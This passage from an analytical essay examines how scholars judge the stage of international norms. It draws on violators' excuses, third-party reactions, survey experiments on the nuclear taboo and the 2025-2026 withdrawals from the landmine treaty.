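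| Violator's response | Stage it suggests | Why it is ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
| Concealment | Cascade or internalization, since the violator expects wide disapproval | Governments hide many operations for military reasons |
| Denial of the facts | Cascade or internalization, since the violator does not defend the act | Denial is easy where outsiders cannot investigate |
| Claim that the act falls outside the norm | Cascade or internalization, with some boundaries unsettled | Repeated narrow readings can leave the norm with little content |
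| Plea of necessity | Cascade, if the norm allows exceptions | Against an absolute norm, the plea attacks its core |
| Claim of exemption | Late emergence or cascade, since the violator accepts the norm for others | A powerful state may simply want to bind its rivals |
| Open rejection | Emergence, or the decline of an established norm | One state's rejection may not reflect what others think |
| No explanation | Before emergence, when nobody expects one | The violator may also be confident that nobody will punish it |

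Each response is better evidence of the audience's views than of the speaker's. A government that lies about a massacre may have no moral objection to massacres, but it evidently thinks that others do.

Concealment is stronger evidence of a norm when it goes beyond what the operation requires. An intelligence agency would hide a prison from the enemy even if no norm forbade it. But Darius Rejali, a political scientist who studies torture, argues that monitoring pushed democracies toward methods that leave no marks. Those methods hide the abuse from doctors, journalists and courts, and torturers would have little reason to do that unless they expected these people to object.

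Governments differ in how readily they explain themselves, so a change in one government's response over time is more useful for identifying a norm's stage than a single response.

### American mines in Korea

The United States argued that it needed land mines in South Korea to slow a North Korean attack on Seoul, which lies close to the border. In September 1997 it asked the states negotiating the landmine treaty for an exception for Korea. They refused, and the United States did not sign.

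Earlier wars support Finnemore and Sikkink's view that these explanations were evidence of an emerging norm. During the Second World War, armies laid huge numbers of mines and felt little need to explain why.

The American government defended mines only on the Korean border, which implied that defending them everywhere would have been harder. In 2014 the Obama administration turned this position into policy by giving up antipersonnel mines outside Korea. The Trump administration lifted the geographic limit in 2020, saying that it could put American forces at a severe disadvantage. That brought the American position closer to open rejection, although the new policy allowed only mines that destroy or deactivate themselves. The Biden administration restored the limit in 2022, then approved sending antipersonnel mines to Ukraine in 2024. These shifting justifications suggest that the United States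 never consistently accepted the norm.

The case has two weaknesses as evidence. The United States never joined the treaty, so it was a holdout and not a violator in the legal sense. It was also speaking partly to campaigners and members of Congress at home, whose pressure could have produced the same explanations even if few foreign governments had cared about mines. The American explanation therefore fits either late emergence or cascade, and cascade is the better reading only because so many other states supported the ban in 1997.

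### Chemical attacks in Syria

On 4 April 2017, the nerve agent sarin killed dozens of people in Khan Shaykhun, a rebel-held Syrian town. Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, called the attack a fabrication. Russia, his ally, said a Syrian air strike had hit a rebel store of chemical weapons. After another attack, in Douma on 7 April 2018, Russia accused Britain of helping to stage the scene.

The two accounts of Khan Shaykhun contradict each other, since a fabricated attack cannot also have released real gas from a rebel store. But neither government defended the use of chemical weapons. They could have argued that the ban does not cover civil wars, or that a government fighting for survival needs every weapon it has. They apparently expected such arguments to do them more harm than an implausible denial. This suggests that states have internalized the norm, at least in the sense that none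 wants to argue against it in public.

Syria's denials are much weaker evidence about its own beliefs. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention only in 2013, under threat of American air strikes. It kept using chemical weapons while denying it, which shows that it had learned what other states expected but had not accepted the norm.

Denial also depends on who can establish the facts. Lesch argues that courts, commissions of inquiry and expert committees establish norm violations, rather than simply observing them, by investigating an event, applying the norm to it and labeling it a breach. In October 2017, a joint team from the United Nations and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the convention, found Syria responsible for the Khan Shaykhun attack. Russia vetoed proposals to extend the team's mandate, which ended that November. Without investigators,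 it is much harder to hold anyone to the ban.

In June 2018 the convention's members got around the veto by voting 82 to 24 to let the OPCW itself assign responsibility for attacks in Syria, and in 2023 it attributed the Douma attack to the Syrian air force. In April 2021 members suspended Syria's voting rights by 87 votes to 15, with 34 abstentions. Opponents called the process political but did not defend chemical weapons. Support for the ban was therefore nearly universal, even though fewer than half of the convention's 193 members voted to punish Syria for breaking it.

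### The United States and torture

Between 2001 and 2008, American officials moved through much of the scale. Until 2003 the government mostly kept its interrogation methods secret. When reports of abuse appeared, it denied wrongdoing and cited its record of respecting the law. A Justice Department memorandum of August 2002 had privately redefined torture so that physical pain counted only if it was comparable to that of organ failure or death. The department withdrew the memorandum after it leaked in June 2004.

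The excuses then shifted toward necessity. In September 2006 President Bush acknowledged secret CIA prisons and defended an "alternative set of procedures" for questioning suspects as effective against terrorism. Officials later admitted that the CIA had used waterboarding, a form of simulated drowning, in 2002 and 2003. They said that more attacks had seemed imminent and that government lawyers had found the method legal.

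For most norms, a plea of necessity is a fairly mild challenge, but the ban on torture allows no exceptions, even in war. Schmidt and Sikkink (2019), in *Breaking the Ban*, therefore call the American policy "covert validity contestation". They argue that the government's legal reasoning attacked the principle that nothing can justify torture, even though in public it seemed to dispute only how the norm applied to terrorists. An analyst who used the scale without reading the norm's text would have missed this challenge to the norm itself.

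McKeown (2007), in *Norm regress*, argued that the norm against torture was dying in the United States. In his account, senior members of the Bush administration were revisionists who deliberately presented torture as necessary, and many Americans came to accept it as a result. He conceded that most of the world still thought the norm right, but warned that further torture by liberal states could cause a crisis of legitimacy for the international norm as well.

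Charli Carpenter, writing on the political science blog Duck of Minerva in 2012, objected that McKeown relied too much on the apathy of the American public. Because the norm governs relations among states, Carpenter argued, he needed evidence of how other governments reacted, and he had no good indicators of that. Carpenter did accept that openly claiming a norm no longer applies differs from breaking it and denying the violation. Activists who force a government to explain a secret practice may therefore lead it to claim a right to that practice.

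Later research supports McKeown more in the United States than abroad. Schmidt and Sikkink report that American opinion shifted in favor of torture after 2001. To study foreign reactions, they used a database of 251,287 leaked American diplomatic cables, which record what officials said in private. They found no state that applauded torture or declared the norm dead. Countries continued to ratify the Convention against Torture, and none withdrew. After 2000, twenty-six countries formally objected to reservations that seemed to undermine the convention, whereas such objections had been rare before.

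Stimmer likewise concludes that other states rejected the American interpretation, although it took them years. America's allies at first accepted its assurances, and some had probably known about the secret flights through their airspace. By 2006 European leaders were openly calling for the closure of the Guantanamo prison. In January 2009 President Obama repudiated the Bush administration's legal opinions and required all interrogators to follow the army's rules. The episode ended in what Stimmer calls norm clarification, since it became harder to argue that waterboarding was lawful.

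Lesch gives more credit to the UN's committee on torture than to governments. The committee found that Israel and the United States had broken the ban in counterterrorism operations. In 2008, after disputes with both, it restated in General Comment No. 2 that the prohibition is absolute. Because experts wrote the comment, it is good evidence that the committee held firm but weaker evidence about states. Rulings on violations do not always make a norm clearer. European institutions found Britain in breach in the 1970s but left the threshold for torture ambiguous.

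The claim that the American challenge did not spread needs some qualification. A European official said in 2004 that Sudan had borrowed the American idea of "illegal combatants" to justify its conduct. Ministers in Comoros later called detainees enemy combatants, and the authorities there used the term "enhanced interrogation techniques". Schmidt and Sikkink also compared torture scores for the forty countries that actively helped the CIA with scores for countries that did not. The groups' averages were similar before 2001, but afterwards the participants' scores worsened relative to those of the other countries, while the world average stayed roughly flat.

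This comparison shows that states can keep endorsing a norm while some of them may be complying with it less. McKeown was probably right about the United States and too pessimistic about the international norm, at least as states expressed it. The comparison cannot show that cooperation caused the abuse, because governments that joined the program may have faced more terrorism, and monitors may have examined them more closely after the program was exposed.

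### Changing the excuse

Governments can learn to resist a norm by using its own terms. Dixon (2017), in *Rhetorical Adaptation and Resistance to International Norms*, calls this rhetorical adaptation and distinguishes four types. Roughly, a government can speak as though the norm did not exist (norm disregard), describe its actions so that the norm seems not to apply (norm avoidance), argue over what the norm means (norm interpretation), or express support for it without admitting a breach (norm signaling).

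Dixon studied six decades of Turkey's official account of the Armenian genocide. Turkish officials have described the deaths of 1915 as a wartime tragedy in which both sides suffered and argued that they do not meet the legal definition of genocide. In 2014 Prime Minister Recep Tayyip Erdoğan offered condolences to the victims' grandchildren without accepting the term "genocide".

The government moved from silence to legal argument, a change that an analyst looking only for an admission would have mostly missed. A legal argument about the definition of genocide is worth making only to an audience that takes the definition seriously, so when a government has to start making one, the norm has probably gained acceptance among that audience. The government itself may accept the norm no more than before, because a more sophisticated excuse can also be a more effective way to resist it.

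### Reactions as a separate measure

Third-party reactions, meaning what states not involved in a violation say or do about it, need their own measure because they can change while the excuse stays the same. The United States claimed self-defense against terrorism in 1986, 1998 and 2001. Stimmer traces how the reactions differed:

- **1986:** The United States bombed Libya after an attack on a Berlin nightclub. France and Spain closed their airspace to the American aircraft, and seventy-nine states voted in the UN General Assembly to condemn the strikes.
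- **1998:** It struck targets in Afghanistan and Sudan after bombings at two of its embassies. Most of its close allies supported it or kept quiet, while Russia, China and the Arab League objected.
- **2001:** It attacked Afghanistan after the September 11 attacks. Only Iraq, Iran, Sudan, Malaysia and Cuba openly opposed the action.

Under the Nicaragua rule, all three appeals to self-defense confirmed the ban on force. By 2001, however, most states had accepted a broader exception to it. This change is visible in how other states reacted, but not in the justifications, which all claimed self-defense. The comparison is imperfect because the nightclub bomb killed three people, while the September 11 attacks killed nearly 3,000.

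The main problem with using reactions as evidence is that governments criticize rivals more readily than friends, so a simple count of condemnations may mostly measure how many rivals the violator has. In 2004 and 2005, some of the harshest critics of American interrogation were governments with poor human rights records. In 2007, China, Iran, North Korea, Syria and Cuba told the United Nations that the United States had no standing to criticize others. Such statements imply that torture is wrong, but they are weak evidence that the governments making them would punish it.

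Criticism from allies is more informative because they have something to lose by making it. According to Schmidt and Sikkink, worries about what would happen to prisoners delayed a Dutch troop deployment to Afghanistan for nearly two and a half years. Finland's parliament held up an extradition treaty with the United States until 2007. After newspapers exposed the CIA's secret prisons in 2005, several host countries immediately ordered them closed, and the agency struggled to find replacements, according to the University of Southern Denmark. Because those hosts had known about the prisons all along, their decision is better evidence that they feared the reaction of their own publics and other governments than that they objected to the prisons.

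To control for political alignment, an analyst can compare how the same government reacts when a friend and a rival do the same thing. If it condemns only the rival, its condemnation is poor evidence of a norm. If it also criticizes the friend, even more quietly, the norm is probably influencing its reaction. Suitable cases are hard to find because both the violations and the evidence for them must be similar.

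States may also be reacting to something other than the norm under study. In April 2018 the United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian targets after the Douma attack, without Security Council authorization. Russia proposed that the Council condemn the strikes, but only China and Bolivia voted with it. The other members may have cared strongly about chemical weapons, cared little about the rules on the use of force, or simply sided with the three allies.

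Some reactions matter even though they do not reverse the violation. O'Mahoney (2024) notes in *The Ripple Effects of the Illegitimacy of War* that states often refuse to recognize the outcomes of wars as legal. A conqueror may hold territory for decades while other governments refuse to recognize its ownership. An analyst who looked only for sanctions or military action would miss this continuing disapproval.

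### Are excuses cheap talk?

An excuse seems to be what game theorists call cheap talk, a message that the sender gives up nothing to send. A government accused of anything will probably defend itself, so the fact that it did may reveal very little.

A calculation with invented percentages shows how far this objection goes. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a norm exists. If violators offer an excuse 90 percent of the time when there is a norm and 60 percent of the time when there is none, hearing an excuse raises that probability only to 60 percent. If they close a useful prison after its exposure 40 percent of the time with a norm and 5 percent without one, seeing a closure raises it from 50 to about 89 percent. The example shows why responses that require violators to give up something useful deserve more weight than verbal ones.

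The content of an excuse can be informative even when the fact that one was offered is not. Syria had several arguments available and chose the one that did not challenge the ban. Even a liar has to guess what the audience will believe and tolerate, so a false excuse can still help the analyst measure the audience's expectations.

Defenders of verbal evidence also reply that a government's excuses can be used against it later. The United States, for example, had once argued in the Security Council that a state's failure to report its use of force contradicted a claim of self-defense. It then failed to report its own actions against Nicaragua. In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice counted this omission as a reason to doubt that the United States believed its own claim of self-defense, though it did not treat the omission as a breach of customary law.

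The torture case provides more tentative support. In a 1999 report to the UN's committee on torture, the American government said that no exceptional circumstances could justify torture. That made it awkward to plead necessity openly two years later, and may help explain why the Bush administration began with secrecy and a new definition of torture. A government that had made no such statement might also have kept its methods secret, so the link is only plausible.

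A government's past statements limit what it can later argue more reliably than they limit what it does. The United States rejected the Nicaragua judgment and vetoed a Security Council resolution calling for compliance, and Congress approved more military aid for the contras in 1986. An excuse is therefore better evidence when the government later gives something up to stay consistent with it, as the United States did in 2002 when it settled for a one-year exemption from the International Criminal Court.

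## Surveys and experiments on what people take for granted

Whether a norm has been internalized depends on what people consider thinkable. Treaty ratifications and speeches are poor evidence of that, so some political scientists test individuals instead. They describe a situation in which breaking the norm would bring some benefit and ask people what they would do. If people have internalized the norm, hardly anyone should be willing to break it, and a larger benefit should change few minds.

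Most of these experiments concern nuclear weapons, whose long record of non-use cannot show what people believe. In ordinary polls, American support for President Truman's decision to bomb Hiroshima and Nagasaki fell from 85 percent just after the war to 45 percent by 2015, according to The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives*. This seemed to show a growing aversion to nuclear weapons, but none of the polls made respondents choose, as Truman had to, between killing foreign civilians and losing many of their own country's soldiers (Stanford News, 2017).

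### Willingness to use nuclear weapons

In *Atomic Aversion*, Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino varied how much better nuclear weapons were than conventional ones at destroying an important target. Americans were far more willing to use nuclear weapons when that advantage was larger.

In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), Sagan and Valentino recreated Truman's choice. In July 2015 they gave a representative sample of Americans a mock news story in which Iran attacked a US warship and Congress declared war. The president could either continue a ground invasion that would kill about 20,000 American soldiers or drop a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city and kill about 100,000 civilians. Fifty-six percent preferred the bomb, as they recall in *Does the Noncombatant Immunity Norm Have Stopping Power?* They concluded that the American public "has not internalized" the nuclear taboo.

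That result depended partly on how few options respondents had. In another version, they could accept a deal that left Iran's supreme leader in place as a spiritual figure without political power. War on the Rocks reports that 41.1 percent chose it.

Dill, Sagan and Valentino (2022), in *Kettles of Hawks*, surveyed people in the United States, Britain, France and Israel because some scholars suspected that Americans were unusual. Israelis were the most willing to use nuclear weapons, the British were the least, and the French and Americans were about equal. In all four countries, a majority or nearly a majority supported nuclear use when it was more effective than the alternative, but support fell as civilian deaths rose.

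Their scenario concerned terrorists in Libya who were preparing a chemical attack on the respondent's capital. In one version, which Battistelli and Farruggia (2025) describe in *Public Opinion Between Rearmament and Crisis of the Nuclear Taboo*, a conventional strike had a 45 percent chance of success and a nuclear strike 90 percent. Either strike would kill 2,700 people, while the terrorists' attack would kill about 3,000. If the attack goes ahead unless the strike succeeds, the expected death toll is 4,350 with the conventional strike (2,700 plus 55 percent of 3,000) and 3,000 with the nuclear one, the same as with no strike at all. Anyone who only counted deaths would therefore prefer the nuclear strike to the conventional one. Choosing it shows that a respondent does not refuse nuclear use absolutely, but it doesn't show enthusiasm for it.

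The newest version of the Iran experiment varied how many American soldiers would die. In *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, Slovic, Peterson and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,957 Americans in autumn 2024. When the story did not mention troop losses, 13.8 percent preferred a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 Iranians, compared with 50 percent when 40,000 soldiers were at risk. For a strike that would kill two million, support rose from 14.8 to 35.9 percent. More than a fifth chose a nuclear strike even to save 100 soldiers.

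At most half of the respondents could therefore have been refusing the smaller strike on principle, although about 86 percent had rejected it when no soldiers' lives seemed to depend on it. Support was lower than in 2015 even though twice as many soldiers were at risk, but this is weak evidence that opinion has changed, because the 2024 respondents were not a representative sample. They were paid volunteers from an online platform, and about 85 percent of them had attended college.

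### Moral refusal and other reasons

Experiments are most useful for separating people's reasons. Because researchers randomly assign each person one version of a story, a large difference in answers probably comes from whatever differs between the versions.

In the 2015 study, some respondents read about a conventional air strike that would kill 100,000 Iranians, the same number as the nuclear strike. Sixty-seven percent preferred the conventional strike to the invasion, compared with 56 percent who preferred the nuclear strike. Since the death tolls were the same, the 11-point gap measures aversion to the nuclear weapon itself, and it is much smaller than one would expect from a taboo.

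Even that aversion may not be moral. *Atomic Aversion* found that Americans who opposed nuclear use mainly feared setting a precedent that might lead other countries to use nuclear weapons against the United States or its allies. That fits a tradition based on prudence better than a taboo. An experimenter could test this by assuring some respondents that no other country would follow the example. Those who still opposed nuclear use would need another reason, unless they didn't believe the assurance.

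People who are willing to use nuclear weapons do not weigh consequences consistently either. Slovic and colleagues found that when troop losses were low, killing two million Iranians had almost as much support as killing 100,000. Respondents were also less willing to save 8,000 soldiers by cutting losses from 20,000 to 12,000 than from 8,000 to zero. The researchers also asked about eight views they associated with punitiveness, such as support for the death penalty. People who held at least five were almost five times as likely to choose a nuclear strike as people who held one or none.

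Attitudes toward chemical weapons provide better evidence that a norm can influence people independently of consequences. *The lesser evil?* (2023) surveyed 2,350 Americans and Britons, who correctly judged nuclear weapons to be more destructive and indiscriminate but were still more averse to using chemical ones. A follow-up found that people associate chemical weapons with terrorists and "rogue states", and nuclear weapons with modern powers. People's aversion therefore seems to depend partly on who they associate with each weapon.

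Some of the stated opposition to chemical weapons is insincere, however. *The Two Faces of Opposition to Chemical Weapons* (Blair, Chu and Schwartz, 2021) measured this with list experiments, in which respondents report only how many statements on a list they agree with. Some respondents' lists include an extra, sensitive statement. If their average is 2.3 and the other group's is 2.0, about 30 percent agree with the sensitive statement, although nobody has had to admit it. By comparing such estimates with answers to direct questions, Blair and colleagues found that 10 to 17 percent of Americans misreport their views on using chemical weapons. People who hide a view probably expect others to disapprove of it. They conform because of social pressure, as states do during a cascade, and have not internalized the norm.

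### Why other polls find more opposition

Direct questions about nuclear weapons produce very different results. In January 2025, Battistelli and Farruggia asked 802 Italians to choose between two statements. Eighty-one percent said that nuclear weapons are fundamentally different from conventional ones and always wrong to use, while 10 percent considered them merely more powerful and sometimes appropriate. In mid-2024, UMass Amherst found that 83 percent of Americans thought it should never be legal to launch a nuclear strike on a populated area.

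Benoît Pelopidas and Kjølv Egeland used similar polls from France, Britain and the United States to challenge the four-country study. Battistelli and Farruggia suggest that a standard poll records a detached opinion, while a scenario provokes a more emotional attitude closer to what a person might do.

The distinction between a norm's validity and its application explains the gap at least as well. A general question measures whether people think the norm is right, and a scenario whether they think it applies in one hard case. Many people who accept the norm seem willing to make an exception when their own soldiers would otherwise die. States showed a similar gap between accepting R2P in principle and applying it to particular cases.

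The beliefs people express in both surveys and experiments can change with how the question is put. Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery repeated the Iran experiment but asked some people to think about law and ethics first. UMass Amherst reports that those people were much less likely to approve the strike, whether or not they knew the law or agreed that civilians should never be a target. Answers also changed within a single survey when Slovic and colleagues later offered their respondents both nuclear strikes along with the ground war. Of those who had earlier chosen the strike that would kill 100,000 people, 11.6 percent switched to the one that would kill two million and 9.3 percent to the ground war.

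Someone who took the prohibition for granted would presumably not need a reminder about the law. But a reminder works only if people already hold beliefs it can bring to mind, so Carpenter and Montgomery's result also counts against the idea that the norm does not influence the public.

### Whether leaders share the public's view

Scholars who believe in the taboo can accept these results and still deny that they reveal much about leaders. Survey respondents do not have to give the order, persuade allies or live with the result. The taboo might also exist mainly among officials and in their institutions' procedures. Logan (2025) argues in *Elite-Public Gaps on Nuclear Weapons* that elites and the public differ partly because most people rarely think about nuclear weapons and know little about them.

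The scenarios may also remove the restraint they are supposed to test. In the four-country study, the mock article's headline reported that the American Joint Chiefs of Staff thought a nuclear strike would double the chance of success, so the country's most senior officers were already discussing nuclear use as an ordinary option. If the taboo works mainly by stopping advisers from making such proposals, it is already broken in the story before respondents answer. Washington Monthly similarly noted that elites would probably speak out in a real case. Gelpi and Assaf (2020) object more generally that fictitious scenarios lack real political stakes.

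Sagan and Valentino reply that their scenarios are realistic, because a taboo is needed precisely when a government is tempted to use nuclear weapons. They also think their results understate the public's willingness to use nuclear weapons, since no survey can reproduce the urgency and anger that Americans felt in 1945. Both sides may be right about what the surveys leave out, and nobody can say which omission matters more. In *Atomic Arguments and Counter-Arguments* (2025), Sagan and Valentino addressed part of the problem by showing people arguments for and against nuclear use, as a public debate would.

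A better test of the reply is to survey the people who might advise on nuclear use or carry it out. *Atomic Responsiveness*, published in November 2025, surveyed British members of Parliament and American and British government employees in policy roles. The researchers varied how much public support a nuclear strike had. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does public opinion shape elite preferences on nuclear weapon use?* (2025), greater public support made policymakers significantly more willing to endorse first use against a country without nuclear weapons. Even if the taboo is stronger among officials, public willingness could weaken it. However, the respondents were still answering a survey, and few would ever take part in such a decision.

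Soldiers' answers also depend on which questions come first. UMass Amherst (2025) polled 818 active-duty American service members and found that 80 percent understood their duty to uphold the law even when ordered to break it. Yet Carpenter and Geraldine Santoso wrote in Minnesota Lawyer (2025) that 69 percent said they would obey an order to drop a nuclear bomb on a civilian city when that question came first. Respondents were much more likely to refuse if they had first answered questions about unlawful orders. Most had evidently learned the general rule, but many did not apply it to this order without prompting.

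UMass Amherst's *As Iran Crisis Unfolded* reports a separate survey of 750 veterans and active-duty personnel, in which 44 percent said they would comply with such an order and 42 percent said they would refuse. The other 14 percent gave different answers, including one respondent who expected to "become violently ill". The survey ran in June 2025, when Israel and then the United States struck Iranian nuclear facilities. Over two weeks that month, support for the president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons fell by 10 percentage points. Carpenter suggests that the taboo may be growing stronger, but respondents might also have lost confidence in the president without changing their minds about the weapons.

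Michal Smetana and Michal Onderco surveyed a representative sample of Russians after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Peace Research Center Prague reports that Russians' views on using nuclear weapons against NATO countries had stayed stable despite the Russian government's nuclear threats.

If fear for their country's reputation restrains leaders, foreign publics matter too. Schwartz (2024) recounts that a 1950 American policy paper predicted a nuclear war would lose more support abroad than at home, and tested this idea in the United States and India by varying which country used the weapon. According to Lawfare, support was no lower for a strike by an ally or partner than for one by the respondent's own government, and support for foreign strikes ranged from 37 to 54 percent. None of the targets had nuclear weapons. Leaders who expect outrage from friendly publics may therefore be overestimating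 it, although foreign governments could still punish a strike that many of their citizens accepted.

### Public support for international criminal justice

Many citizens are willing to use nuclear weapons, which no government has done since 1945. By contrast, the public sometimes supports a norm of international criminal justice that governments contest. Simmons and Jo count public opinion as evidence of that norm's strength, partly because civilians are often the victims of atrocities and courts need them as witnesses. They also argue that citizens' support for a norm makes it harder for their government to abandon it for convenience.

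The United States has not joined the International Criminal Court, but in a 2014 poll 60 percent of Americans thought it important for their country to take part in international organizations that support human rights and hold individuals accountable for mass atrocities. A 2005 Gallup poll of 67 countries found that about 45 percent of people supported the court and only 13 percent viewed it negatively. At the time, the court had not yet issued an arrest warrant, and many people knew little about it. The political scientist Erik Voeten concluded that respondents were expressing general values. Such answers show that the idea of punishing atrocities is popular, but they are weak evidence of what people would accept in a particular case.

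Kenya is a harder test because the court had summoned its president, Uhuru Kenyatta, and his government campaigned against the court. Sixty-one percent of Kenyans still agreed that prosecution by the court was important in fighting impunity, and 86 percent thought Kenyatta had been right to honor the summons. Fifty-five percent opposed leaving the court.

Opinion divided along ethnic lines. As many as 87 percent of Luo, who mostly opposed Kenyatta, supported the court, compared with 34 to 44 percent of his Kikuyu and Kalenjin supporters. The national figures therefore partly measure what people thought of Kenyatta. But political loyalty cannot explain why at least a third of people in the groups that backed him also supported the court. Simmons and Jo conclude that the public accepts the core norm against impunity but disagrees about how to apply it. The evidence fits that conclusion but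 does not show that Kenyans took international prosecution for granted.

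## Where the indicators disagree and how scholars combine them

Different kinds of evidence often place the same norm at different stages. The ban on antipersonnel mines shows this well because it has a precise treaty, more than 25 years of annual monitoring and, since December 2025, its first withdrawals.

An antipersonnel mine explodes when a person touches or comes near it. Members of the landmine treaty promise "never under any circumstances" to use, produce, stockpile or transfer such mines. They must destroy their stocks within four years and clear mined land within ten, and they cannot attach reservations.

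### The mine ban in late 2026

Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Landmine Monitor 2025 Major Findings* (2025) counted 166 members of the treaty and 31 states outside it. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland then left, and Lebanon joined. A year later, in November 2026, the treaty had 162 members, according to *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026), a summary of that year's Landmine Monitor by the mine-clearance charity MAG.

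The membership has changed over the past twelve years in ways the count alone does not show, since the total was also 162 in late 2014. Sri Lanka, the State of Palestine, the Marshall Islands, Tonga and Lebanon have joined since then, while five European states, including Finland, have left. Tonga had little use for mines, but Finland relied on them to defend its border until it joined in 2012, and it then destroyed more than a million. Finland's decisions to join and later leave are therefore much better evidence of the norm's strength or weakness than Tonga's decision to join.

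Most members have done what the treaty requires. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) reports, citing the latest Landmine Monitor, that 94 countries have finished destroying their stockpiles, more than 55 million mines in all. Thirty-two members have cleared every known minefield on their territory. In 2025 clearance teams released 163 square kilometers of land and destroyed 115,000 antipersonnel mines, according to MAG's *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026). But Greece and Ukraine both missed their deadlines for destroying stockpiles by more than a decade.

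The norm also seems to have influenced states that never joined the treaty. More than fifty states once produced antipersonnel mines, compared with about a dozen in recent years. Landmine Monitor 2020 confirmed new use by only one government, Myanmar's. The United States, China and Russia were outside the treaty at the time, and their armies still had large stocks.

That restraint has weakened. UNOG Newsroom's *UNIDIR Press conference* (2025) records that, at the launch of the 2025 edition, its researchers named Myanmar, Russia, Iran and North Korea as recent users of mines. Myanmar and Russia used them extensively. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) adds that states are producing and acquiring new mines.

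Casualty totals are a poor measure of compliance. Mines and other leftover explosives killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, 10 percent more than in 2024, but that total includes casualties from old shells and from improvised mines laid by armed groups. The total can also rise when a war ends. In Syria, casualties rose by more than half because civilians were returning home after the Assad government fell (Associated Press, *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high*, 2026).

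Casualties from factory-made antipersonnel mines are somewhat more informative, since armies are the main buyers. These casualties tripled between 2020 and 2024 to 1,540, the most since 2011, according to MAG's *2025 Landmine Monitor out now* (2025). Even this figure lags behind armies' conduct, because a mine can injure someone decades after an army laid it.

### The withdrawals

In March 2025 the defense ministers of Poland and the three Baltic states jointly recommended leaving the Mine Ban Treaty, saying the military threat to countries bordering Russia and Belarus had grown significantly. Two weeks later, Finland announced that it also intended to leave. After the required six months' notice, the Baltic withdrawals took effect in December 2025, Finland's in January 2026 and Poland's on 20 February 2026. According to *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026), no humanitarian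 disarmament treaty had ever lost so many members.

The governments leaving the mine ban treaty argued that their own countries could no longer do without mines, not that every army should be free to use them. They promised to keep following the laws of war. Under many norms, their argument would be a request for an exception. Because the mine ban allows no exceptions, the argument challenges the norm's core, much as a plea of necessity challenges the ban on torture.

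Only five of 166 members, or 3 percent, have left the treaty, but most members have no strong reason to want mines. The treaty has lost most of its support among the members with the most obvious reason to fear a Russian invasion. Eight members had a land border with Russia before the withdrawals. Finland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have since left, and Ukraine has tried to suspend its obligations. The other two are Norway, which publicly regretted Finland's decision, and Belarus, which is Russia's ally.

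That comparison somewhat understates the norm's strength because it defines the group after the fact. A fairer denominator would include threatened members elsewhere. Moldova has stayed in the treaty with Russian troops on its territory. Lebanon joined on 1 May 2026, although its neighbors Israel and Syria have not, and Human Rights Watch's *Lebanon Joins Mine Ban Treaty* (2026) says it did so "in the midst of a crisis". This is the best recent evidence that the norm can still attract a country with real enemies. It is only one case, though, and a country that already suffers from mines laid by others may value the treaty for different reasons than Finland did.

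The five states that left gave notice and waited for it to run out, though they could have kept their membership and prepared in secret. Finland, Lithuania and Poland announced plans to produce mines before they had formally left. The five evidently take legal procedure seriously but saw little need to hide their intentions. Their conduct is better evidence of the norm that states should keep their treaties than of the norm against mines.

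### Ukraine's attempted suspension

Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because a state that is at war when its six months' notice runs out stays bound until the war ends. In July 2025 it instead declared that it was suspending the treaty's operation. Global Rift reports that Ukraine's foreign ministry said Russia's mass use of mines had created "an asymmetric advantage for the aggressor".

The legal case for suspension is weak. The Vienna Convention lets a state suspend a treaty when another member of that treaty commits a material breach, but Russia is not a member of the landmine treaty. The Convention also allows suspension after a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the parties did not foresee the change. The landmine treaty restricts withdrawal during a war, so its drafters did foresee war. The practical objection is at least as serious. Armies mostly need mines in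 wartime, so a ban that members can suspend in wartime would prohibit very little.

Ukraine's moral case is stronger. It is fighting an invader that uses mines freely, and its restraint does not protect its civilians from Russian mines. A defender of the ban can reply that Ukrainian mines would also endanger Ukrainian civilians for decades, but the Ukrainian government may reasonably consider that a smaller danger than losing the war.

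Ukraine appears to have acted on its view. According to UN News (2025), Landmine Monitor found indications of new Ukrainian mine use in 2024 and 2025, apparently including mines dropped by drones, but the extent was unclear.

Many states objected to the suspension. Canada and the UN said the treaty does not allow it. Switzerland decided in October 2025 to submit a formal objection, according to Counter-IED Report's *Clearing the Mines 2025* (2025). These objections deserve some weight because several came from governments that otherwise support Ukraine. But objecting required little of these governments. Canada continued to help Ukraine, and the United States had approved sending Ukraine antipersonnel mines in 2024.

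Cambodia responded very differently to a similar accusation. Global Issues' *Landmine casualties hit four-year high as treaty setbacks deepen* (2025) recounts that Thailand presented evidence in 2025 that newly laid mines had injured its soldiers along the Cambodian border. Cambodia, a longstanding member with one of the world's worst histories of mine injuries, denied laying them. That year, one member denied using mines, another claimed the right to set the ban aside, and five gave notice that they were leaving. An analyst who followed only one of these disputes could have placed the norm at almost any stage of the life cycle.

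### Scoring the norm indicator by indicator

| Indicator | Evidence on the mine ban | Stage it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty membership | 162 of 197 states, but five departures and several major military powers outside | Late cascade, with decline in one region |
| Domestic implementation | 94 countries have destroyed their stockpiles and 32 have cleared their land | Internalization among most members |
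| Speech | Wide support in principle, but states near Russia argue that they need mines | Late cascade generally, decline near Russia |
| Conduct of non-members | Most avoid using mines; four were recent users | Cascade, weaker than in 2020 |
| Conduct of threatened members | Signs of Ukrainian use, allegations against Cambodia, planning by departed members | No internalization |
| Violators' justifications | Cambodia denies use; Ukraine claims a wartime right to suspend | Mixed |
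| Third-party reactions | Objections even from Ukraine's friends, but no serious penalties | Cascade |

The speech row is based partly on the UN General Assembly's annual resolution supporting the treaty. In the years before the withdrawals, it usually passed with more than 160 votes in favor and none against. China voted for it without joining the treaty, so the vote overstates how many states accept the ban for themselves. The table has no row for public opinion because researchers have run far fewer experiments on attitudes toward mines than toward nuclear weapons.

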